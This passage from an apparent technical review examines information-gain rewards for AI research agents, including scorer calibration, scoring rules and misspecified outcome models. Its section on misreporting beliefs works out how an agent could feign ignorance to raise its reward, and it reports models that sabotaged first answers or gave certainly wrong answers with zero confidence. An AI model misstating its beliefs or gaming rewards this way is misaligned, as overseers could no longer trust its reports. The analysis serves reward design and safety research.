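These slopes somewhat exaggerate the problem. A model that writes its probability as text gives slightly different numbers each time, and this noise lowers the measured slope. The measure also ignores results that left the stated probability unchanged, which were 68% of the total for the best model. The classifier had the best Brier score but still overreacted badly. Noise can't explain its slope of 0.41, because it always gives the same number for the same input.

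A scorer that overreacts to evidence gives the agent too much reward for starting on a question and too little for finishing it. Suppose a test is right 75% of the time, but the scorer updates as if it were right 90% of the time, starting from a prior of 0.5. It awards 0.53 bits for the first run, when the correct reward is 0.19. After two positive results, it is 98.8% sure when only 90% is justified, so it awards 0.03 bits for a third run, when the correct reward is 0.07.

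Models overreact to some kinds of evidence more than others, which matters because a scorer that overreacted equally to everything might still rank first experiments the same way. In the drug data, every model gave too little weight to results from other drugs that work in the same way, judged against a relevance ranking by expert biologists. All except Ibis0 gave too much weight to genome-wide summaries, which say little about any single gene. An agent rewarded on those beliefs would collect too many summaries.

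### Choosing experiments with trained beliefs

Igoe and colleagues also tested whether better beliefs lead to better experiments. They used 512 hypotheses from each field. Each hypothesis had 16 possible experiments with hidden results, and a system picked one experiment at a time and saw its result.

To compute EIG, they needed a way to imagine the results. Each candidate experiment directly tests a hypothesis of its own, such as whether the same drug affects the gene in another cell line. The classifier first estimates the probability, s, that the result will support this local hypothesis. A second model, the simulator, then writes one plausible supportive result, y⁺, and one unsupportive result, y⁻. Finally, the classifier reads each imagined result and revises its belief about the main hypothesis. The factored estimator combines these steps:

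EIG(x) ≈ H(now) − s · H(after y⁺) − (1 − s) · H(after y⁻)

Suppose the current belief in the main hypothesis is 0.5 and the probability of a supportive result, s, is 0.25. If a supportive result would raise the belief to 0.8 and an unsupportive one would lower it to 0.4, the estimated expected information gain is 1 − 0.25 × 0.722 − 0.75 × 0.971, or 0.09 bits. This takes three calls to the classifier and two to the simulator for each candidate, far fewer than nested Monte Carlo.

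The first experiment chosen this way reduced uncertainty by 0.155 bits on average. When the researchers instead asked a model to name the most informative experiment, the best result was 0.062 bits, and choosing at random gave 0.023 bits. A version that replaced the simulator with real results from the training data reached 0.131 bits.

The headline claim of 2.5 times as much information compares 0.155 bits with 0.062, and the classifier measured both. The classifier also predicted the results, revised the beliefs and labelled the simulator's training data. The EIG method looked for experiments that would change the classifier's beliefs, and was then scored on how much those beliefs changed. Opus 5 had no access to them, so an experiment that was informative given its own beliefs could have scored badly. The classifier's overreaction probably also inflates the scores, but it does so for every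 method and may not change the ratio much.

A better measure is the probability given to the true answer, since a method can't improve it by making the classifier confidently wrong. On this measure, the EIG method reached a given level with 30–40% fewer experiments than random choice, but it only slightly outperformed Opus 5. The classifier supplied these probabilities too, so even this comparison isn't fully independent. In the drug data, the field least affected by overlap between training and testing, the EIG method and the best frontier model were statistically tied on bits.

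Although Ibis0 was calibrated, it did no better than the other models when the researchers asked it to name the best experiment. The advantage appeared only when they computed EIG explicitly. It is unclear how much of the advantage came from the better beliefs and how much from the calculation, because both EIG methods used the trained classifier. BED-LLM's success with untrained models suggests that the calculation accounts for a good part of it.

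### Beliefs that break Bayes' rule

Igoe and colleagues found that the classifier gave slightly more weight to whatever evidence it read first. Under Bayes' rule, the order would not matter. The classifier was less consistent in combining results. When it read one supporting and one refuting result together, the combined effect differed from the sum of the separate effects by a factor of 2.6 in the odds, compared with 5.7 for the original Qwen3.

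These inconsistencies matter because EIG is reliable only if the possible posteriors average to the prior. Suppose a scorer starts at 0.5, considers both results equally likely, and would move to 0.8 after a positive result and 0.7 after a negative one. Its uncertainty falls either way, so the formula gives an EIG of 0.20 bits. But if both results would raise its probability, it should have started with a higher one. Most of this reward comes from the scorer's tendency to grow surer whenever it reads something. A scorer that instead drifts back towards 0.5 whatever it reads can give a useful experiment a negative score.

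Developers can detect this without knowing any answers by comparing the average of the predicted posteriors with the prior. In the example, the average is 0.75 but should be 0.5.

Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward*, met a similar problem when they trained models to search for documents before answering a question. Misleading documents can leave a model less certain, which earns it a negative reward, and they consider this a useful deterrent. They were more concerned that a model could be rewarded for becoming more certain of a wrong answer. They therefore rewarded the increase in the log-probability of the correct answer instead of the fall in entropy. This requires knowing the correct answer, so it works for training questions with known answers but not for open research.

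Another remedy is to compute the posterior by formula, as BED-LLM and AR-BED do, instead of asking the model for it. This makes the arithmetic consistent, but the posterior will still be wrong if the inputs are wrong. The agent also has to use the same formula for real and imagined results. Otherwise, if the predicted change in belief is large but the real result barely changes the belief, the scorer will keep rewarding the same test.

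### Base rates and expert forecasts

The simplest alternative to a language model's prior is a base rate, the share of similar hypotheses that have turned out to be true. Base rates are easy to compute and protect against extreme overconfidence, but they give every hypothesis in the group the same prior, so they can't show which one is most worth testing. They also depend on an unbiased record. The psychology papers that Scheel, Schijen and Lakens compared give a base rate of 0.96 for ordinary papers and 0.44 for registered reports. A decisive test is worth 0.24 bits with the first prior and 0.99 bits with the second, so a scorer that learned its base rate from the ordinary papers would treat a very uncertain hypothesis as nearly settled.

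Pooling the forecasts of many experts can distinguish between hypotheses. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasts with the results of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The combined forecasts of 119 experts had a correlation of 0.87 with the actual effects, compared with 0.89 for GPT-4's forecasts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5's. This was a single study, and nobody can assemble 119 experts for each of the thousands of experiments an agent might propose.

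Human experts may be most useful for recognizing which results they can't predict. *SciPredict* (2026) asked models and human experts to predict the results of recent experiments in the natural sciences. The models were right 14–26% of the time and the experts about 20%. But the experts were right about 80% of the time on questions they considered predictable and about 5% of the time on those they thought only an experiment could answer. The models could not distinguish their reliable predictions from their unreliable ones. For a scorer, this ability matters more than accuracy, because an expert who admits ignorance sets a prior near even odds, which keeps the reward for the experiment high.

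### Models that forecast study results

Much of the evidence for using language models as forecasters comes from social science. The largest test is *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar et al., *Nature*, 2026), which covered 70 survey experiments from the United States, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4 simulated the participants' answers under each condition, and the researchers compared the simulated answers across conditions to predict the effects. The predictions were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, including for studies that were not public when GPT-4's training data ended.

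But the predicted effects were systematically too large. Correlations don't reflect this error because they depend only on relative sizes, but a prior built from the forecasts would include it. Suppose a study has a 50% chance of a significant result, and a forecaster doubles the expected effect, so that the chance appears to be 97.5%. If the question is only whether the result will be significant, this error lowers the study's calculated expected information gain from 1 bit to 0.17 bits.

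Accuracy also falls on harder questions. It was lower in a second set of 15 very large studies, though still comparable to that of pooled experts. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) reports that an earlier version of the work found low correlations for field experiments and for differences between demographic groups. *The AI interviewer* cites a project that repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants. GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. In another project, GPT-4 correctly predicted the outcomes of published field experiments about 78% of the time, but *Simulating Public Opinion* notes that it did worse on studies about gender or in non-Western settings. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri,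 Wu and colleagues trained models on individual responses from 210 experiments, which improved their predictions for studies absent from the training data.

In AI research, models' prior beliefs are less useful unless the models are trained to forecast results. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) gave models pairs of research ideas and asked which would work better. Frontier models of the time, such as o3, did no better than guessing. For *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan built 11,488 such pairs from public leaderboards. After training, an 8-billion-parameter model picked the better idea 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. The test ideas were new to the model, but most came from the same leaderboards and years as the training ideas. The researchers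 also kept only pairs with a clear difference in performance, whereas an agent often has to choose between small variations on one idea.

Predicting a single experiment appears to be harder. In *Predictive Credit* (2026), a model forecast the results of 60 machine-learning experiments. Unprompted, it never gave a complete prediction, meaning one with a direction, a size and something to check along the way. When asked for one, it gave one 59 times and got the direction right in 34 (58%), which is within the margin of error of chance.

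Even a perfect forecaster would sometimes be wrong because experiments are noisy. *TasteVal* (2026) reran 24 machine-learning experiments nine times each, changing only the random seeds, to estimate how much forecasting error is unavoidable. The agent's prior should treat that part of the error as noise, since the agent learns nothing lasting about it by running the experiment.

New questions are the hardest for all these forecasters, and they are where a research agent most needs a prior. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) tested three models on 500 questions about scientific results. Without web search, they scored between 0.47 and 0.57 on yes-or-no questions, though they did better on multiple choice. With web search, Claude Sonnet scored 0.67 on yes-or-no questions about papers published after its training data ended. When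 the researchers restricted the search by date, its score fell to 0.58, almost the same as without search. The other two models fell to 0.49. Unrestricted search probably helped by finding later publications, which won't exist when an agent is choosing an experiment that nobody has run.

Training can improve calibration on other kinds of new question. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) trained a small model on roughly 2,100 questions about future events, which reduced its calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128. But Ibis0's results in unfamiliar fields suggest that a scorer can learn to be cautious in general without learning which new hypotheses are plausible. Developers could move its priors towards even odds in any field where nobody has tested them, which would prevent the agent from leaving a false belief untested. However, the reward would then no longer distinguish open questions from settled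 ones, and the agent would use some of its experiments to confirm what specialists already know.

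## Misreporting beliefs to raise the reward

The scorers in the previous section were sometimes wrong, but they reported what they believed. If the agent supplies the prior used to calculate its reward, it can get a higher reward by misreporting its beliefs. Developers have a reason to ask the agent for the prior, because it may know more about the question than any other model they could consult.

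### Feigned ignorance

Suppose an agent is 90% sure of a hypothesis and proposes a test that would settle whether it is true. The test would leave no uncertainty, so its EIG is the entropy of the agent's stated prior. The agent earns 0.469 bits if it reports its belief honestly, but 1 bit for the same test if it claims to be only 50% sure.

Developers could instead use the realised reward, which is the logarithm of the agent's final probability for the true answer minus the logarithm of its initial probability for that answer. This also averages 0.469 bits for an honest agent. But a perfect test raises the final probability to 1, whose logarithm is 0, so the reward depends only on how low the initial probability was. An agent that expects the hypothesis to be true therefore does best by claiming that it is almost certainly false. If it claims a probability of 1%, it receives 6.64 bits nine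 times out of ten and 0.01 bits otherwise, or 5.98 bits on average.

| Probability the agent states | Entropy formula (bits) | Final log minus first log (average bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (honest) | 0.469 | 0.469 |
| 50% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 10% | 0.469 | 3.005 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 5.98 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 8.97 |

Under the entropy formula, the false report that earns the most reward is 50%, whereas the difference of logarithms has no best false report because the reward keeps rising as the stated probability approaches zero.

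The agent could learn to misreport its beliefs without planning to, because its written probabilities vary from one attempt to the next and GRPO would reinforce those that raise the reward.

### Adding a score for the first forecast

The obvious repair is to make the agent pay for an inaccurate first forecast. The log score, which is the logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to the truth, is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score. Let q be the probability that the agent first gave to the answer that turned out to be true, and r the probability it gave to that answer at the end. Adding λ times the log score of the first forecast gives

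reward = log r − log q + λ · log q = log r + (λ − 1) · log q

With a perfect test, log r is zero and only the last term remains. If λ is below 1, the agent still gains by making q small. At λ = 0.5, claiming 1% earns an average of 2.99 bits, compared with 0.23 for honesty. At λ = 1, the first forecast has no effect on the reward. The agent loses by lying only when λ is above 1. At λ = 2, claiming 1% earns an average of −5.98 bits, compared with −0.469 for honesty.

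At λ = 2, this agent prefers questions it can already answer, which is the opposite of what EIG was supposed to achieve. Its average reward is −1 bit on a question it considers even, −0.469 bits on one where it is 90% sure, and 0 bits on one it can already answer. Adding a fixed bonus for each experiment makes these rewards positive but doesn't change their order.

The formula does work if someone else chooses the question. An honest agent's average reward is the EIG minus λ times the entropy of its prior, and that entropy is the same for every test of one question. With a prior of 0.5 and λ = 2, the 0.9/0.1 test averages −1.469 bits and the unrelated coin toss averages −2. The difference, 0.531 bits, is the first test's EIG. But the developers need to know the correct answer to compute the reward, and a noisy test does not reveal it, so the formula is mainly useful for training on questions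 with known answers.

With the entropy formula, no value of λ makes the agent exactly honest. An agent that is 90% sure would claim about 71% at λ = 1 and about 88% at λ = 10. This is because a small lie barely lowers the log score, while entropy rises steadily as the claim moves towards 50%.

### Why ignorance cannot pay more than knowledge

A different formula would not solve the problem, because an agent that knows the answer can report the same beliefs as an agent that does not. This argument does not seem to have been published in this form, but it is close to standard results about scoring rules.

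Take an agent that is uncertain about a question and follows whatever strategy earns it the most. Let U(h) be its average reward when the true answer is h. Now take a second agent that knows the answer is h. It can make the same reports and choose the same experiments as the uncertain agent, and it then earns U(h) too. If K(h) is the most it can earn, K(h) is at least U(h) for every answer. Averaging over the possible answers gives

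Σ p(h) · K(h) ≥ Σ p(h) · U(h)

A reward that increases with an agent's private uncertainty would have to violate this inequality. If a test is certain to reveal the answer to a yes-or-no question, EIG should give 1 bit to an agent that considers both answers equally likely and 0 bits to an agent that already knows the answer. But the agent that knows the answer can report 50%, propose the same test and receive the same 1 bit.

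The argument rests on four assumptions:

- The reward depends only on the agent's reports, the experiment it chooses, the outcome and the truth. The developers cannot look inside the agent to see what it knows.
- Both agents have the same questions and experiments available, and pretending costs nothing.
- Both agents maximise their average reward.
- The answers occur as often as the uncertain agent expects.

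The argument also covers partial knowledge, since an agent with a private clue can always act as if it had never seen the clue. It shows only that ignorance cannot raise an agent's average reward, not that an agent earns more on every question it understands.

McCarthy proved the closest published result in 1956. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2020) describes it as showing that a scoring rule is proper only if an honest forecaster's expected score is a convex function of its belief, meaning that the graph curves upward or is straight. The graph of entropy curves downward, so no proper rule can give an honest forecaster an expected score equal to the entropy of its belief.

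A scheme designed to correct for lies would fail too. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, point out that if a rule gives the agent a best report for every belief, some proper rule makes the same payments. Developers therefore lose nothing by considering only rules under which honesty is best.

### Paying forecasters to learn

Economists have studied the related problem of how to pay a forecaster who has to spend effort to find anything out. In the model in *Optimal Forecasting Incentives* (Osband, 1989), an agent can make a forecast more precise at a constant cost per unit of precision, but the planner who pays the agent can verify neither the cost nor the precision. The planner wants honest forecasts and the right amount of learning.

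Rewarding an expert for honest reports does not guarantee that the expert will learn much before reporting. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of an expert who can flip a coin repeatedly, at a cost, before forecasting how it will land. Every proper scoring rule rewards the expert for reporting its belief accurately, but some make it worthwhile to flip the coin many more times than others.

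Li and colleagues look for the scoring rule that gives the greatest incentive to learn when every score must lie between 0 and 1. They score only the final forecast. A forecaster who does no research can only report the prior, so the incentive is the average score with research minus the average score without it. A forecaster gains nothing by feigning ignorance at the start, because no score depends on a first forecast.

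For a yes-or-no question with an even prior, the best rule gives a reward of 1 if the forecast is on the correct side of 50% and 0 otherwise. Suppose research would move the forecast to either 60% or 40%. Under this rule, the research raises the average reward from 0.5 to 0.6. Under the quadratic (Brier) rule used to train two versions of Ibis0, it raises the average reward only from 0.75 to 0.76. If the forecaster is a language model that loses reward for long reasoning, the extra 0.01 might not make up for that loss.

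The stronger rule's drawback is that it gives the same reward for a report of 60% as for 99%. A scorer needs to know which one the forecaster believes, since a perfect test has an expected information gain of 0.97 bits at 60% and 0.08 bits at 99%. Li and colleagues note that mixing in a small amount of a stricter rule would give the forecaster a reason to be exact. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) finds that the quadratic and logarithmic rules are each best in some situations, depending on what the designer knows about the research available to the forecaster.

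When there are many questions, letting the forecaster choose which one is scored can encourage research. Suppose there are ten questions with even priors, and research has a one-in-ten chance of answering each. If the reward is the average over all ten, research raises it by only 0.05. If the forecaster picks one question to be scored on after doing the research, the gain is about 0.33, because there is a 65% chance that it has found at least one answer. But the forecaster always picks the question it is surest about, so this method doesn't help find questions that are still open.

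Li and colleagues assume that the designer already knows the prior, as do Liu and Saona. That is reasonable in Li and colleagues' main application, in which students grade each other's work and the teacher knows the average grade. But the developers of a research agent hope to learn the prior from the agent.

### What trained models have done

There appears to be no published case of a trained model misreporting its prior beliefs to increase its reward for information gain. However, several systems compute this reward from the beliefs of the model being trained. One of them is ASIG, which Hartmann and colleagues trained without a penalty for drifting from the original model.

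Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, trained models to play Twenty Questions with the difference-of-logarithms reward and an added reward for winning. They measured the probability that the model itself gave to the target before and after each answer. Increases in that probability were rewarded but decreases were not penalized, so a model that went from 10% to 40%, back to 10% and up to 40% again would earn 4 bits for 2 bits of progress.

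The larger of their two models, with 4 billion parameters, won 33.7% of its games after this training, compared with 13.3% before and 24.4% for a version trained without the belief reward. A separate model answered the questions, so the model could not have won these games by shifting its beliefs alone. Training collapsed when the belief reward had a weight of 0.5 or more. The belief reward has no upper limit and could have outweighed the reward for winning, so the collapse is not evidence of misreporting.

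Such systems read the belief from the probabilities the model assigns to words, and training reinforces the questions it writes, not the belief. *A²TGPO* (2026) makes this separation explicit by treating the measured information gain as a fixed number during each update. Beliefs can still drift, because the same parameters produce both the questions and the beliefs. The danger of misreporting is greater if the model writes its beliefs as part of the output that training reinforces. *Rewarding Beliefs, Not Actions* (2026) describes such a system, in which the training signal reaches the written beliefs as well as the reasoning and the actions. If such a system also rewarded changes in belief, training would directly reinforce misstatements that raise the reward.

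The nearest observed case comes from training models to correct their own answers. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) pays a bonus of α · (r₂ − r₁), where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for the first and second attempts and α is ideally above 1. If the model also earns r₁ and r₂ themselves, the total is

(1 − α) · r₁ + (1 + α) · r₂

With α above 1, a correct first attempt lowers the total, just as an accurate first forecast lowers the reward when λ is below 1. The method's initial training stage could limit this problem. It rewards the second attempt while keeping the first close to what the original model would have written (*Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, 2025).

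*Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) also rewards a model for correcting a flawed first answer. A model can exploit this by making its first answer worse so that there is something to correct, and the researchers say this has happened in their own code. In the runs they report, however, first answers became more accurate with training. The exploit also involved answers, not stated probabilities, so it shows only that training can find this kind of strategy.

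There is better evidence that models learn to prefer what they are already sure of. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, had models answer questions and state their confidence, c, that the answer was right. One reward was the Brier score alone, −(1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. The best possible reward is 0, and a model can guarantee it by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of 0. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way got fewer than 0.1% of the questions right on each of the four datasets. Late in this training, a typical response was "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. When rewarded only for correct answers, the model had got 95% of the easiest mathematics questions right.

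The models reported their confidence honestly, but they changed the answer until they could be certain of it, just as the agent with λ above 1 picks a question it can already answer.

Adding a point for each correct answer helps only if the point is large enough compared with the penalty. When Tan and colleagues doubled the Brier penalty, an honest model with a probability p of being right earned an average reward of p · (2p − 1). That average is negative when p is below 0.5, so giving up earns a higher reward on hard questions. On reading questions with some of the sources removed, accuracy was 9.6% on the hardest group, compared with 21.0% under the reward for correctness alone, and 53.0% on the easiest group, compared with 62.7%. The same reward made the model give up almost completely on one set of mathematics questions but hardly affected it on another.

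With the ordinary Brier penalty, the average reward is p², which always rises with p. Accuracy stayed close to its level under the reward for correctness alone. Combining the correctness reward with this penalty encourages a model to answer as well as it can and to be honest about its confidence. The combined reward is still highest for easy questions, so it does not help an agent choose what to study.

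### Using a separate scorer

Developers can remove the incentive to feign ignorance by taking the prior from another model. AR-BED does this with a fixed scorer, so the agent's claims about its own beliefs can't change its reward. By the copying argument, an agent that knows the answer still earns as much as one that doesn't, but it no longer earns more by pretending not to know.

The agent can still earn rewards by testing questions that it can answer but the scorer cannot. Suppose the scorer gives even odds to a hypothesis that a paper settled after the scorer's training ended, and the agent has read the paper. A perfect test earns the agent 1 bit, although the agent learns nothing. If the scorer knows what specialists know, the reward may be justified, because testing the agent's private hunch produces evidence that other people can check. But if the scorer is merely out of date, the agent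 earns rewards for repeating published work.

Letting the scorer search the literature would reduce the problem, but it would not reveal what the agent has found out itself. An agent could run a small pilot experiment, learn the answer, hide the result and then collect the full reward for the main experiment. The scorer therefore needs an automatic record of everything the agent runs. It should also judge the design without reading the agent's argument for it, because the agent could use that argument to claim that a question is open when it already knows the answer.

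### Paying a separate forecaster for accuracy

A fixed scorer may be poorly calibrated. Developers could instead train a forecaster with a proper scoring rule and use its beliefs to reward the agent that proposes experiments. Igoe and colleagues did this with Ibis0, but they finished training it before it chose any experiments, so it could not influence which forecasts would be scored.

If training continues while the research is under way, the forecaster may gain such influence. Suppose it is 90% sure of hypothesis A and 50% sure of hypothesis B, and the agent can run a perfect test of either. With honest forecasts, the agent tests B, and the forecaster's average Brier penalty is 0.25. If the forecaster instead reports a 1% probability for B, the EIG of testing B falls from 1 bit to 0.08. The agent then tests A, which has an EIG of 0.469 bits, and the forecaster's average penalty falls to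 0.09. The false forecast goes unpenalized because nobody tests B. Developers can remove this incentive by scoring the forecaster only on questions chosen at random, but this means running some experiments that the agent would not have picked.

The forecaster and the agent also have to be separately trained models. If one model does both jobs and is trained on a weighted sum of the two rewards, the weight on accuracy plays the same role as λ, and training again rewards either misreporting beliefs or choosing easy questions.

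### Recording the prior before choosing the question

Another option is to have the agent state its beliefs about a whole list of hypotheses before it chooses one to test. This helps if every forecast on the list is scored, including those for hypotheses the agent doesn't test. Stating beliefs first does little by itself, because an agent that expects to choose later can still feign ignorance.

Suppose the agent chooses between hypotheses A and B again, with λ = 2. If the developers score only the forecast for the hypothesis it tests, its average reward is −0.469 bits for testing A and −1 bit for testing B, so it chooses A. If they score both forecasts, the accuracy part of the reward averages −2.94 bits whichever it tests. Testing A adds 0.469 bits and testing B adds 1 bit, so it chooses B. Reporting its true beliefs still earns the agent the most on average, because λ is above 1. This is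 consistent with the copying argument, since an agent that knew both answers would avoid the penalties and earn more in total.

Scoring the forecasts requires someone to find out whether each hypothesis on the list is true, which choosing experiments well was meant to avoid. Developers could check a random 5% of the hypotheses and give each of those scores 20 times the weight. The average reward would be the same, but individual rewards would be very noisy. At λ = 2, a single wrong forecast made with 90% confidence would lower the reward by 133 bits. Someone other than the agent also has to supply the list, because the agent could fill it with hypotheses it already understands.

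### Asking a panel

A panel limits how much any one forecaster can affect the prior. If ten members are all 90% sure and the prior is their average, the reward for a perfect test is 0.469 bits. If the agent is one of the ten and reports 0%, the average falls to 81% and the reward rises to 0.70 bits. Leaving the agent off the panel removes that gain.

The members need their own reasons to be honest. Bayarri and DeGroot (1989), in *Optimal Reporting of Predictions*, studied experts whose weight on a panel depends on how well they predict, and found that an expert trying to increase that weight may not report honestly. A prize for the best forecast can be worse. Suppose ten members all think an event is 70% likely, and tied members share the prize. If all ten report honestly, each gets a tenth of the prize. If one says 80% while the others say 70%, that member has a 70% chance of winning the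 whole prize.

Human members may also dislike risk. In an example from Liu and Saona, an analyst who is 75% sure that a project will succeed can report 75% and earn either $93.75 or $43.75, or report 50% and earn a certain $75. The honest report earns $81.25 on average, but a cautious analyst may prefer the certain amount. If a panel's forecasts drift towards 50% for this reason, settled questions will look open and the reward for testing them will be too high.

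Osband found that competition between forecasters tends to benefit the planner much more than letting each one reveal its expertise by choosing among contracts. This supports using several forecasters, provided their knowledge differs. Copies of one language model mostly share knowledge and gaps, so if the agent can answer a question that one copy can't, the other copies probably can't either.

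## When the model of the experiment is wrong

Even a scorer with a good prior gives the wrong reward if its outcome model does not describe the experiment. Statisticians call a model misspecified if the process that produces the data is not among those the model allows. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026) point out in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* that misspecification does harm twice when a system chooses its own data, because the system uses the same model to select the experiment and to interpret the result.

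### A test that measures nothing

Suppose the scorer's model treats a test as 90% accurate, but the instrument is broken and its readings are random. With a prior of 0.5, the scorer awards 0.531 bits for running the test. The reading then moves its probability to 0.9 or 0.1. Its entropy falls by exactly the predicted 0.531 bits, so the scorer's own measure doesn't reveal the fault.

Half the time, however, the belief moves away from the truth. Before the test, the scorer assigns the true answer a probability of 0.5, for a log score of −1. Afterwards, it assigns either 0.9 or 0.1, for a log score of −0.152 or −3.322. These are equally likely, so the average is −1.737. The reward is 0.531 bits, but the experiment lowers the scorer's average log score by 0.737 bits.

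A test can do harm without being pure noise. The table shows what one reading does to a scorer that believes the test is right 90% of the time, and what it would do for a scorer that knew the real accuracy:

| Real accuracy | Reward (bits) | Average change in log score | Change if the scorer knew the accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.531 | +0.531 | +0.531 |
| 80% | 0.531 | +0.214 | +0.278 |
| 70% | 0.531 | −0.103 | +0.119 |
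| 50% | 0.531 | −0.737 | 0 |

Below an accuracy of about 73%, this scorer would do better to ignore the reading.

Catanach and Das (2023), in *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification*, give a general version of the third column. Their expected generalised information gain averages the change in log score over results from the true process rather than results predicted by the scorer's model. Unlike ordinary EIG, it can be negative. They also warn that a design method with a wrong model may keep choosing similar experiments and produce a poor dataset.

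The broken test shows how that can happen. With a working test, the expected total reward for a yes-or-no question can't exceed 1 bit, because the reward for each run shrinks toward zero as the scorer's belief approaches certainty. The broken test's random readings often contradict each other and push the belief back to 0.5, where the next run is worth 0.531 bits again. An agent receives 2.09 bits on average from ten runs of the broken test and about 7.6 from a hundred. After ten runs, there is also a 75% chance that the scorer is at least 98.8% sure of one answer, and in half of those cases the answer is wrong.

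The fault would show up in the record, because the scorer's outcome model predicts that the first two runs will agree 82% of the time, while random readings agree only 50% of the time. Updating the prior by Bayes' rule does not use this discrepancy, because it changes the probabilities of the hypotheses but not the outcome model.

### Missing answers and imaginary causes

The broken instrument is a case of a wrong outcome model. A scorer can also have an accurate outcome model for every hypothesis it knows about but be missing the true hypothesis. For example, it might give even odds that the earlier compound kills bacteria by damaging cell walls or by blocking protein production, when the compound actually damages DNA. Each of the scorer's two explanations has its own 0.9/0.1 test, and both tests work.

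A negative cell-wall test raises the probability of the protein explanation to 0.9, and a negative protein test then returns it to 0.5. The scorer awards 0.531 bits for the first test and 0.211 for the second, and the cycle can then repeat. The agent earns 0.742 bits per pair, the same as it could by lying about its results, even though it has reported everything correctly. The scorer gave two negatives in a row a 9% chance, but their real probability was 81%. It can't conclude that both explanations are wrong, because its probabilities for the two must add up to 1.

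A scorer can also treat noise as learnable. Suppose an agent trains small language models, and the scorer assumes that each random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in a training run) either reliably helps or reliably hurts. It assigns each possibility a 50% probability and assumes that one run shows which is true with 90% accuracy. In reality, a seed that was lucky once is no more likely to be lucky after the next change to the code, so even accurate measurements of its luck don't help predict later runs.

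This fault can do more harm than the broken test because there is always another question to ask. Each new seed adds 0.531 bits of reward, so a hundred seeds add 53 bits. A reward based on information gain excludes noise only if the outcome model represents it as noise.

### The mammals-only experiment

Kriz and colleagues tested what happens when the hypothesis set is too narrow. They trained one Twenty Questions player with a scorer that used a list of 100 varied animals, and another with a scorer that used a list of 100 mammals. They then asked both players to identify animals of any kind. The question "Is it a mammal?" had an EIG of about zero under the second list, because every target on it was a mammal. If half the possible targets are mammals, the question has an EIG of nearly 1 bit.

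The player trained on mammals identified 16.7% of the test animals, compared with 41.3% for the other player. The mammal-trained player learned 0.35 bits per question, and the other learned 0.48. At 0.35 bits per question, finding one animal among 200 would take about 22 questions, but the game allows only 20.

The researchers also split the test into 25 mammals and 25 other animals. The player trained on mammals did worse on the other animals than the same model did before any training. It also did worse on the mammals than the player trained on varied animals, even though its scorer had a suitable list for mammals. Kriz and colleagues suggest that a wider list exposes a model to a greater variety of features, which helps even within one group. The narrow list also hurt performance on plants, celebrities and countries.

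The researchers restricted both the scorer's list and the training targets to mammals, so some of the damage may come from training on a narrower range of targets rather than from the faulty reward.

### Choosing the highest estimate

A scorer's errors matter more when an agent chooses from many designs. The design with the highest estimated EIG is likely to be good, but the scorer has also probably overestimated its EIG. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimiser's curse in 2006.

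Suppose there are 100 possible designs, whose true EIGs follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.3 bits and a standard deviation of 0.1. The scorer's errors follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and the same standard deviation. The highest of the 100 estimates will average 0.655 bits, but that design's true EIG will average only 0.477. The scorer therefore overrates the chosen design by 0.18 bits on average, even though it has no bias on a typical design. With 1,000 designs, the gap grows to 0.23 bits.

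If developers know how unreliable the estimates are, they can correct them by moving each one towards the average. Here, halving the distance to the average gives the right answer. The correction doesn't change the ranking when all the estimates are equally unreliable. It matters more when some designs are unfamiliar, because their estimates need a larger correction, and an unfamiliar design that ranked first may no longer do so.

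When the outcome model is wrong, training on EIG can be worse than using it once to pick an experiment. Random sampling errors differ each time a design is scored and tend to cancel over many rounds, but a fault in the outcome model gives the same error every time, so its effect builds up. Suppose one proposal in a thousand uses a broken instrument that the outcome model treats as right 95% of the time, for an EIG of 0.714 bits, and all the others use working tests with an EIG of 0.531 bits. A system that picks the best of 15 random proposals would choose the broken instrument about 1.5% of the time. If training instead raised the odds of proposing it by 10% per round, the agent would use it half the time after 73 rounds.

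A separate, fixed scorer removes the agent's incentive to misstate its beliefs, but any error in the scorer lasts throughout training, so a question it overrates stays overrated.

The evidence supports only part of this argument. The mammals-only experiment shows that a model trained on an incomplete hypothesis set does badly outside it. BED-LLM's failure with a list that included animals already ruled out shows that choosing by EIG can be worse than not calculating it. Neither experiment tested whether an agent given a broken instrument would learn to prefer it. We can only infer that it would from how reinforcement learning works. This inference is fairly safe if the agent tries the instrument often enough for training to reinforce it, but we don't know how often that happens in real research.

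### Using one model to design and another to interpret

Statisticians have proposed several ways to handle a wrong model, mostly for experiments in which a person or a program picks the design directly. One is to use a second model to generate the simulated results and the original model to analyze them. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Barlas, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) describes two versions. Overstall and McGree (2022) take the results from a single alternative model that may be closer to the truth, while Catanach and Das average over a set of candidate models.

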